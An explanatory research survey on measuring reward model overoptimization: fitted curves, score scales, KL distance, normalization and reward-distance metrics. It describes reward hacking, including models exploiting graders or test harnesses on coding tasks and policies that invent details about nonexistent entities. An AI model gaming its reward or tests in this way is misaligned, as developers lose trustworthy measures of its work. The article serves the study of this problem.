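# Why reward hacking and overoptimization results are hard to compare across studies

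## How an overoptimization curve is made

Overoptimization is a failure that appears when developers train a language model to score well on an imperfect measure of quality. The score and the quality rise together at first, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. It is one form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task. Researchers study overoptimization with a standard plot that shows how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point on the horizontal axis, and both the imperfect score and a better measure of quality on the vertical axis.

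These plots look much the same from paper to paper, so readers may compare them even when the results are not comparable. Two 2023 studies tested the same remedy, an ensemble, which pools the scores of several scoring models so that no single model's errors steer the training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, concluded that cautious pooling practically eliminates overoptimization under one optimization method and, with a small extra penalty, prevents it under another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, and reported that their experiments led to "more negative conclusions" than the earlier paper's.

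Coste and colleagues report improvements of up to about 75% in the final quality score. Eisenstein and colleagues report that, on one summarization task, a judge preferred the optimized model's answer to the original model's on 90% of prompts with their best ensemble and on 85.3% with a single scoring model. One figure cannot be converted into the other, so they do not show which ensemble worked better. The plots do not show this either, because different judges supplied the quality scores, and because one team used the simplest optimization method with up to 12,500 samples per prompt while the other stopped at 64. The difference in conclusions could come from the ensembles, the models, the training data (human preferences in one case, machine-made labels in the other) or the measurement.

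### Policies, reward models and distance

The policy, π, is the language model being optimized. It defines a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before optimization, and it has usually already had some fine-tuning on example answers.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers typically build one by giving a language model a scalar output and training it on pairwise preferences, records of which of two responses to a prompt an annotator liked better. The link between preferences and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

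P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, which matters a great deal for the vertical axis.

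The proxy reward is the score that the optimization raises. The gold reward is the score or judgment that a study treats as true quality. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

There are two common ways to raise the proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone: the reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. It often maximizes

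mean proxy reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy and λ, the KL coefficient, sets its weight. Many papers write this coefficient as β, but β also names a parameter of the fitted curves, so λ is the safer symbol.

KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is also the usual measure of how much optimization has taken place. To compute it, researchers draw responses from the optimized policy and average log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The result is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At a KL of 6 nats, the optimized policy's responses are, on geometric average, about 400 times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy.

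For best-of-n there is no need to estimate anything, since a formula gives the distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rough way to estimate how far best-of-n sampling moves from the reference distribution. Keeping the best of n samples resembles sampling from the top 1/n of that distribution, which would give a KL divergence of log n nats. The exact value is less than 1 nat smaller: 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. At larger n, each further nat takes roughly 2.7 times as many samples, so the compute required grows quickly.

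### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The curve in its present form comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Earlier work had observed the rise and fall but had rarely measured it carefully. The effects are small and fitting a curve requires many points, so careful measurement takes a great many human judgments. The three OpenAI researchers replaced the humans with a large reward model and treated its scores as the ground truth.

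They worked with GPT-3 models in the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training models to follow written instructions. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. The policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score counted as preferred, every time and without noise. This produced 100,000 labeled pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. (They also trained two smaller proxies, and excluded them because their accuracy was near chance and they did not fit the trend.)

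The researchers then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. For best-of-n, they ranked one large pool of responses by proxy reward and computed the average gold score of the top-ranked response over all possible subsets of size n, so a single pool yields the whole curve. In nearly all the PPO runs λ was zero, so no penalty limited how far the policy drifted. Finally, they scored the optimized responses with the gold model, rescaled the scores, averaged them over prompts and plotted them against KL distance on a square-root axis.

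The averaging matters because single prompts do not follow the curve. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, it selected a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected a remark about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer. The label "gold" describes the model's role in the experiment and is little evidence that the answers it prefers are right.

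Averaged over many prompts, proxy reward kept climbing, while gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined less. More training pairs also helped, although below about 2,000 pairs the proxies barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, yet its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for a comparable change in reward. Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold in *Lecture 9* of the same course. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds distance without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little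 distance.

### The two fitted forms

Gao and colleagues summarized each gold curve with two numbers. Because KL distance grows like the square of a small change in the policy, they used its square root, d = √KL, as the variable. For best-of-n the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold gain, the mean gold reward of the optimized policy minus that of the reference policy, so R(0) = 0. α governs the gain that optimization would bring without overoptimization, and β governs how fast the losses grow with distance. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data, and both are in the units of the gold score.

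Setting the derivative to zero locates the peak. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold gain of α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL distance. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold gain of β times that d, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance. Although both forms use the letters α and β, a coefficient from one has no meaning in the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-n form peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1, and the reinforcement learning form peaks at about 403 nats with a gain of 5.

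The best-of-n form correctly predicted gold scores beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose the form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the gold scores followed the extrapolated curve. The extrapolation was shorter than the sample counts suggest, because a sixtyfold increase in n raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning form had no equivalent test. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had seen the full curves when they chose the form. It also fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. A variant with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but extrapolates worse. A power law also fixes the slope but adds a third parameter, and its best fits were close to the logarithm anyway.

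Neither form describes the proxy reward well. It grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicted it poorly, and Gao and colleagues left open the question of which form would fit better.

They did offer an explanation for the two coefficients, based on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the gain that is real equals

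Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When gold reward and noise have equal variances, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward. This kind of noise makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward but cannot make gold reward fall, so the downturn must have another cause. The researchers mainly suspect that optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the proxy's scores no longer track quality. If they are right, noise lowers α and unfamiliar responses account for most of β.

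*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning form of the formula to *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and so have no proxy score to plot. It replaces gold reward with a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the optimized policy's response to an opponent's. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. Because its α and β are in units of win rate, they can't be compared with the 2022 values.

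### The choices inside a curve

Researchers still use the 2022 design, with newer models and some variations. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained three families of small policies and proxies against a gold reward that averages two models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the height of the peak depends on the number of preference pairs. The table lists these studies alongside the three older ones.

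| Study | Source of the gold reward | Largest n (KL distance) | Other optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model, which also labeled the training pairs | 60,000 (10.0 nats) | PPO, mostly with λ = 0 |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model, which also labeled the pairs; 25% of labels flipped in some runs | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | PPO for 3,000 steps in most runs |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies; separately, a prompted judge | 64 (3.2 nats) | PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several values of λ |
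| Wang and colleagues | Mean of two 8B reward models | 256 (4.5 nats) | Reinforcement learning for 600 steps, mostly with λ = 0.005 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model, which also labeled the pairs | 8,192 (8.0 nats) | Reweighting of existing samples, no training of the policy |

Five choices affect how an overoptimization curve looks. One is the scale of the scores, since a reward model trained on preferences has no fixed zero or unit. A second is normalization, which tries to supply both. Wang and colleagues standardize every reward model against the pooled answers of their three starting policies, while Aouad and colleagues subtract each prompt's average and divide by one fixed standard deviation, so a reward gain of 1 is a different quantity in the two papers.

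The third choice is how to compute KL distance. Best-of-n has a formula for it, but reinforcement learning requires an estimate from samples, and Coste and colleagues average half the squared log-ratio of the two policies instead of the log-ratio itself. The fourth is where to end the curve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ends its best-of-n curves at 5 nats, half the distance the 2022 experiment covered, and readers can't distinguish a curve that ends before its peak from one that has no peak. The fifth is the gold standard, which may be a reward model that labeled the proxy's training data, a reward model trained on the same human preferences, or a language model acting as judge.

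These choices can change the shape of a curve as well as its labels. In Wang and colleagues' runs, gold reward largely flattened after its peak while proxy reward kept rising. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. Gold reward did fall more with a looser penalty, by 0.067 standard deviations at λ = 0.001 compared with at most 0.007 at λ = 0.01 and above. It fell steeply in the 2022 runs, most of which had no KL penalty. A reader who overlooked this difference could take the flattening as evidence that newer models resist overoptimization.

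### Curves and hacking rates

The same name is often used for a second kind of result. Lambert notes that reward hacking now also occurs when developers train models on coding and other agentic tasks, where a model may exploit the grader or the test harness instead of solving the problem. Studies of this behavior usually report the share of attempts in which the model cheated. This rate describes one model on one set of tasks, and it depends on how someone defines an exploit. Unlike an overoptimization curve, it requires no reference policy or KL distance and has no peak. A curve can also turn downward without anyone identifying an exploit.

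Wang and colleagues report both an overoptimization curve and a hacking rate for the same policies. To measure the rate, they asked the policies about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things, and counted how often each policy invented details. After optimization against one of the proxies, the rate was 97% for one family of policies and 100% for the other, up from 83% and 95%. Most of the behavior was therefore present before optimization. A curve measured as a gain over the reference policy accounts for that baseline, but a hacking rate does so only if the researchers also test the model they started from.

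## Reward scores have no natural zero or unit

When the gold scores on an overoptimization curve come from a reward model trained on preferences, their zero and unit are arbitrary. Changing the scale alters some features of the curve but not others. A nonlinear change can even create or remove the decline that defines overoptimization.

### Preferences fix only differences

Take a reward model r and add a constant C(x) to every score it gives for prompt x:

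r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

σ(r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for all responses to the same prompt doesn't change the probability it gives each recorded preference, so the preference data cannot favor either the original scores or the shifted ones. The constant can also differ between prompts. For example, it could be +3 for a recipe request and −40 for a coding question. Eisenstein and colleagues call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

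This freedom can ruin an ensemble. Suppose three reward models agree closely about the responses to a prompt, but training has left them with constants of 0, +5 and −5. The lowest score then always comes from the third model and the median from the first, so pooling by minimum or median ignores the other two. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the training loss:

η · (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

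Here η is a small positive number. The term pulls the two scores of a pair toward opposite sides of zero, which fixes C(x). Zero then represents the average of the responses the annotators compared. Scores center on zero whether a prompt's two answers are both excellent or both poor, so a score of 1 does not mean the same quality in both cases. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as factuality labels, do not need this correction.

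Plotting the gain in gold score over the reference policy removes the arbitrary zero from a curve. Each prompt's constant enters the mean scores of both the optimized and reference policies, so it cancels as long as both answer the same prompts. It does not cancel in raw scores or percentage improvements. A rise from 0.5 to 1.0 is a 100% improvement, but after adding 10 to both scores it is less than 5%. The improvement of up to about 75% that Coste and colleagues report therefore has meaning only relative to their choice of zero.

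### Label noise sets the unit

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that annotators prefer the better response 73% of the time. Less careful annotators might prefer it only 62% of the time, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn a gap of 0.5 for the same two responses. The unit of reward therefore depends on how consistently annotators choose, as well as how much the responses differ.

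With noiseless labels, reward scores may have no natural unit. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores always lowers the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.127 when the gap between the two scores is 2 and 0.018 when the gap is 4, and it never reaches zero. The final scale then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly regularization limits the scores. In practice, a reward model also gets some pairs wrong, and the loss on those pairs grows with the scale. These errors limit the scale as label noise would, so a weaker model ends up with smaller gaps.

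Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels in their 2022 experiment. They note that such labels omit the gold model's confidence and leave the proxies miscalibrated. After the experiments, they corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by the factor that made them best predict a set of soft labels, which record that confidence.

Random label flips, like the 25% that Coste and colleagues added in some runs, do set a finite unit. Suppose annotators compare three responses equally often and pick the better one 75% of the time in every pair. If there were only one pair, the best-fitting gap would be ln 3, or 1.10. Three pairs cannot all have that gap, because the gap between best and worst must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit puts neighboring responses 0.76 apart and the extremes 1.51 apart. These gaps reflect only the responses' rank, so they would be the same whether the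 gold model scored the best response slightly or far above the rest.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Noiseless comparisons reveal only which option has the higher reward. Noisy comparisons also reveal how large the gap is, through the error rate, provided that the noise level is known and the chance of a mistake shrinks with the gap exactly as the logistic formula assumes. The result does not carry over to many other kinds of noise.

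### Multiplying the gold score

Suppose a study multiplies every gold score by a positive number a. For best-of-n the fitted curve becomes

a · d(α − βd) = d(aα − aβd)

so both coefficients grow by the factor a. The same happens to the reinforcement learning form. The effect on the peaks follows directly:

| Fitted form | Peak position, before and after | Peak gold gain before | Peak gold gain after |
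|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | a · α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d = e^(α/β − 1) | βd | a · βd |

The positions of the peaks depend only on the ratio α/β, in which the scale factor a cancels. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, tripling the gold scores raises the gain at the best-of-n peak from 1 to 3, but the peak stays at 4 nats. The gain at the reinforcement learning peak rises from 5 to 15, and that peak stays at about 403 nats.

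Readers can compare peak positions, and the share of the peak gain that a policy has lost by the end of a run, without knowing the unit of the gold score, although comparing the distances at which peaks occur raises other problems. Readers cannot compare α, β or peak heights between studies with different gold models. Within the 2022 experiment, the trends in α and β across proxy sizes can be compared because one gold model scored every policy.

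A caption in that paper's appendix mixes up the two kinds of quantity. It labels a plot of the maximum best-of-n gold scores predicted by the fitted formula as α/2β, but α/2β is the position of the peak, and the maximum score is α²/(4β). Tripling all scores would triple the maximum score but leave α/2β unchanged. The two expressions agree only when α = 2. The version that Gao and colleagues published at ICML 2023 has the same caption. It is unclear from the caption alone whether the plotted values have the same error.

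Researchers can remove the unit by expressing reward as a share of its possible range. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this in small simulated environments, where the true reward runs from 0 to 1. Its main measure of overoptimization is the true reward at full optimization pressure minus the true reward at the peak. For a language model, nobody knows the best and worst mean gold reward that any policy could reach, so researchers need another source for their unit.

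The proxy-gold gap is harder to compare across studies than the gold curve because it depends on two scales. If a proxy is exactly twice the gold reward, it ranks all responses correctly, yet the gap widens as the policy improves. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against using the gap to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration and suggests also reporting how much it has changed from the starting policy. Subtracting the starting gap removes a constant offset, but the gap in the doubled-proxy example would still grow.

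### A nonlinear change can create a peak

Some changes keep the order of all responses but alter the spacing between their scores. A hypothetical training run starts from a reference policy, passes through policy A and ends at policy B. The table shows what happens when a study relabels every gold score of 2 as 1.5.

| Policy | Gold scores of its responses | Mean before relabeling | Mean after relabeling |
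|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | Always 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 with probability 0.55, otherwise 0 | 1.1 | 0.825 |

Gold reward rises throughout the run on the original scale, but after relabeling it peaks at A and then falls, as in a textbook case of overoptimization. The responses are the same, and the relabeled scores rank them in the same order. The reverse relabeling, from 1.5 to 2, would remove a decline that a study had reported.

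B's win rate over A is 55% on both scales, because a win depends only on which response scores higher. But the win rate changes with the opponent. Against the reference policy, A wins every time and B wins only 55% of the time.

The two scales differ in how much an excellent response is worth compared with the risk of a bad one. Noiseless comparisons of single responses cannot show which scale is right. Noisy comparisons can if the Bradley-Terry model holds, since annotators should prefer a response scored 2 over one scored 1 about 73% of the time, but a response scored 1.5 over one scored 1 only 62% of the time. A judge could also compare the policies as gambles, choosing between a certain score of 1 and a 55% chance of the best response. Skalse and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that preferences between such gambles determine the total reward of a sequence of actions, up to a shift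 and a positive multiplier.

A decline in mean score remains a decline under any order-preserving relabeling of the scores if the later policy is no more likely than the earlier one to score above any given threshold, and is less likely to score above at least one. The decline from A to B does not meet this condition, because B is more likely than A to score above 1. Readers cannot check the condition when a study publishes only mean scores.

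### What each optimization method ignores

The scale of the proxy scores can also affect which responses the optimization produces, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores within a prompt. Any change that preserves this order, such as squaring positive scores, taking their logarithms or squeezing them between 0 and 1, leaves the selected responses and their gold scores the same, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt.

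Reinforcement learning maximizes mean reward, so the spacing between scores matters. If the scores in the table were proxy scores, training would favor B over A on the original scale and A over B after relabeling. Adding a constant C(x) does not change the best policy, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number does not change which policy has the highest mean either, but with a KL penalty it changes the balance between reward and KL distance. Gao and colleagues expected their own rescaling to have little effect on their PPO runs, because their optimizer, Adam, adjusts for the scale of the loss.

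Some developers deliberately change the spacing between reward scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies an order-preserving transformation to Bradley-Terry rewards and changes nothing else in training. This improved helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a separate model, more than training on the untransformed rewards did. *InfAlign* (2024) transforms rewards to train a policy for use with an inference-time procedure. It proves that for any such procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary KL-penalized training produce the best policy for that procedure. Two reinforcement learning studies can therefore use proxies that rank every response identically and still obtain different gold curves.

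### Which changes leave behavior intact

Researchers have studied more generally when two reward functions are equivalent. They usually work with a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

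R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel over a long sequence of steps, except for one that depends on the starting state. The agent cannot influence that state, so its best policies stay the same. *S′-redistribution* moves reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward fixed. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 whichever way a fair coin lands could instead give 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.

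Only these three changes, alone or combined, preserve the ranking of all policies. Many more changes preserve the optimal policies, since the rewards of inferior actions can vary widely as long as those actions stay inferior. Skalse and colleagues point out that training often fails to reach an optimal policy, so it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking. The whole ranking is the relevant standard for an overoptimization curve, because almost all the policies on the curve are not optimal.

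The theory becomes simpler for language models. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual setup, the prompt is the starting state, the entire response is one action, and there is no discounting or second step. Potential shaping then adds only a constant for each prompt. If the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, S′-redistribution has nothing to redistribute. Two rewards therefore order all policies identically exactly when

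r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + C(x), with a > 0

and a must be the same for every prompt. Multiplying the gold score belongs to this family, and relabeling 2 as 1.5 does not.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Two reward functions can have very different numbers and produce the same behavior, so subtracting one from the other is a poor test of similarity. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

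R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random from chosen distributions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Potential shaping, shifts and positive scaling don't change it. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward, as long as the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies visit.

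EPIC is not invariant to S′-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that S′-redistribution alone can produce two rewards that order all policies the same way but have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that are also unaffected by S′-redistribution. A STARC distance converts each reward to a standard form, divides it by a measure of its size and compares the results. One standard form subtracts the expected value of each state under a chosen policy. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards order all policies identically. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss for every pair of policies, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for at least one pair.

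In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, the STARC estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order but were much too large. For example, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance was 0. They think the estimation method turns all sampling noise into extra distance.

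For single responses, STARC's standard form can subtract the mean score of the reference policy's responses to each prompt. Dividing the result by its typical spread is close to the normalization that Aouad and colleagues use. EPIC, applied literally, draws random actions without regard to the state, so it would score responses unrelated to the prompt, such as a pasta recipe for a coding question. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raised the same objection for physical environments, where EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution and gets inaccurate values.

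### Why the curves rarely include these distances

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC and STARC when researchers have data with ground-truth rewards. Experiments with a gold reward model have this data, but overoptimization studies rarely report either distance. Some add a simpler measure of agreement to the usual plot. Eisenstein and colleagues track the rank correlation between reward models during training and find that it falls, especially when the KL penalty is weak. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, reports a rolling correlation between proxy and true reward that stays near zero. A plain correlation is unaffected by shifting or rescaling a reward, but it does not remove the constants that differ between prompts.

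The theoretical guarantees may also be of little use for language models. EPIC's bound contains a factor that grows when the optimal policy visits transitions that are rare in the sample. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a reward model always produces the top-scoring response, which the reference policy might almost never produce. If the sample came from the reference policy, the bound would then be too loose to rule anything out. Overoptimization moves policies toward these rare, high-scoring responses.

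*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between automatically designed rewards and each benchmark's own reward in robotics and simulated movement tasks. The rank correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. This is compatible with the theory, since EPIC does not guarantee that distant rewards produce bad policies, but it means that a large distance would have been a poor warning of failure in these experiments.

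*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is a partial exception. In this study, the researchers repeatedly collected new preferences, retrained the proxy and optimized the policy again. They standardize proxy and gold rewards so that rewards with the same ordering of policies count as equal. They then compare the two sets of scores with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. This uses more information than comparing two means, but it would not, alone, detect a proxy that matched the gold model's distribution of scores perfectly while assigning the high scores to the wrong responses.

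## How studies normalize scores before plotting them

Reward scores have no fixed zero or unit, so researchers usually rescale them before plotting. Rescaling does not change the responses, but it affects how large a gain looks, how steep the curves are and where the proxy and gold reward curves separate. Rescaling methods vary widely, even among studies that share an experimental design.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied an ensemble that saves compute by having its members share most of one network. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) replaced the trained proxy with simple formulas that reward features such as length. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained policies against the worst reward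 function that still has a given correlation with the proxy, in four simulated environments and one language-model task.

| Study | Zero of the gold scores | Unit of the gold scores | Treatment of the proxy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mean score of the initial policy | Standard deviation of the gold scores | Same zero; rescaled to fit soft labels |
| Coste and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Second vertical axis |
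| Eisenstein and colleagues (example responses) | Mean of an unspecified set | Standard deviation of that set | Z-scores as well |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Separate panels |
| Kim and Seo | Mean of an unspecified set | Standard deviation of that set | Same kind of normalization |
| Aouad and colleagues | Each prompt's mean at n = 1 | One fixed standard deviation | Divided by each proxy's own standard deviation |
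| Liu and colleagues | Mean under the reference policy | Standard deviation under the reference policy | Same kind of normalization |

### The zero, and percentage gains

Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0, which lets readers read the gain in gold score directly off the axis. When a study has several initial policies, researchers must choose between one zero for all of them and a separate zero for each. In the comparison of 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies, the main reinforcement learning plot does not start every run at 0, so it shows the larger policy's higher starting score. An appendix plot starts every run at 0, which makes the gains easier to compare but hides the difference in starting scores.

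Percentage improvements also depend on where a study sets the zero of its score scale. A rise in gold score from 0.8 to 1.4 is a 75% improvement. If a researcher adds 1 to every score, the same rise, now from 1.8 to 2.4, is a 33% improvement.

The best-known percentages in this literature come from Coste and colleagues, whose abstract reports that cautious ensembles improve best-of-n performance by up to 70%. Their results section gives improvements of about 75% when a quarter of the training labels are wrong and about 30% when all are correct. These improvements are relative to the average final gold score of policies optimized against single reward models, not to the reference policy's score.

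The paper does not state where zero lies. The documentation for the published code, *llm optimization*, describes result files that list a proxy score and a gold score for each n, but does not mention recentering. The percentages therefore probably use the gold reward model's raw output, with the zero point that resulted from its training. Suppose the single models ended at 0.8 and the ensemble at 1.4. If the reference policy scored −1, the ensemble's gain over it would be 33% larger than the single models' gain. If the reference policy scored 0.4, the ensemble's gain would be 150% larger.

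Win rates in the same paper were nearly equal with noisy and correct labels, although the headline percentage gains differed by a factor of 2.5. The gold model scored the answers of an ensemble that penalizes disagreement higher than those of the single models on 58.2% of prompts with noisy labels and 57.2% with correct labels. The difference in percentage gains may be partly because single models trained on noisy labels ended with lower gold scores, so the same gain was a larger percentage. The ensemble may also have won by larger margins in the noisy setting, which a win rate doesn't measure.

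### Pooled and within-prompt standard deviations

Gao and colleagues divide the gold scores by their standard deviation. The result depends on which scores they use to compute it, because some prompts receive higher scores than others whatever the answer, and some answers to the same prompt score higher than others. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues call one of their normalization steps unnecessary in hindsight.

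Suppose scores have a variance of 3 between prompts and 1 within prompts. The pooled variance is 3 + 1 = 4, so the pooled standard deviation is 2, while the within-prompt standard deviation is 1. A raw gain of 1 is 0.5 pooled standard deviations or 1.0 within-prompt standard deviations. Two studies with identical results could therefore publish curves that differ in height by a factor of two if one normalizes by the pooled standard deviation and the other by the within-prompt one.

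The pooled figure also depends on the arbitrary constants in each prompt's scores, which add to the variance between prompts. If the constants raised that variance from 3 to 8, the pooled standard deviation would be 3 and the same gain would shrink to 0.33. The within-prompt standard deviation would not change.

A within-prompt unit also helps readers judge how much improvement is possible. If the gold scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a perfect proxy gains about 2.5 within-prompt standard deviations with best-of-100. On the pooled scale of the first example, that limit would be 1.25. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts with 8,192 responses each and found a longer tail of low scores for every prompt, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so the real limit is probably somewhat lower.

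Aouad and colleagues use the same fixed standard deviation for all their proxies, so readers can compare peak heights within the study. They do not say whether this standard deviation is pooled or within-prompt, so readers lack the conversion factor they need to compare those heights with another study's.

Liu and colleagues normalize scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. They also publish raw scores, because earlier work used them. The table shows both scales for ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), an existing method that penalizes a policy for departing from the situations and actions typical of the reference policy. The last column can be calculated from the others.

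| Task | Reference policy, raw true reward | ORPO, raw true reward | ORPO, normalized | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004.33 | −666.13 | 16.91 | 20 |
| Pandemic response | −12.01 | −12.84 | −1.04 | 0.8 |
| Glucose monitoring | −79,700 | −49,700 | 6,000 | 5 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 8.30 | 0.065 |

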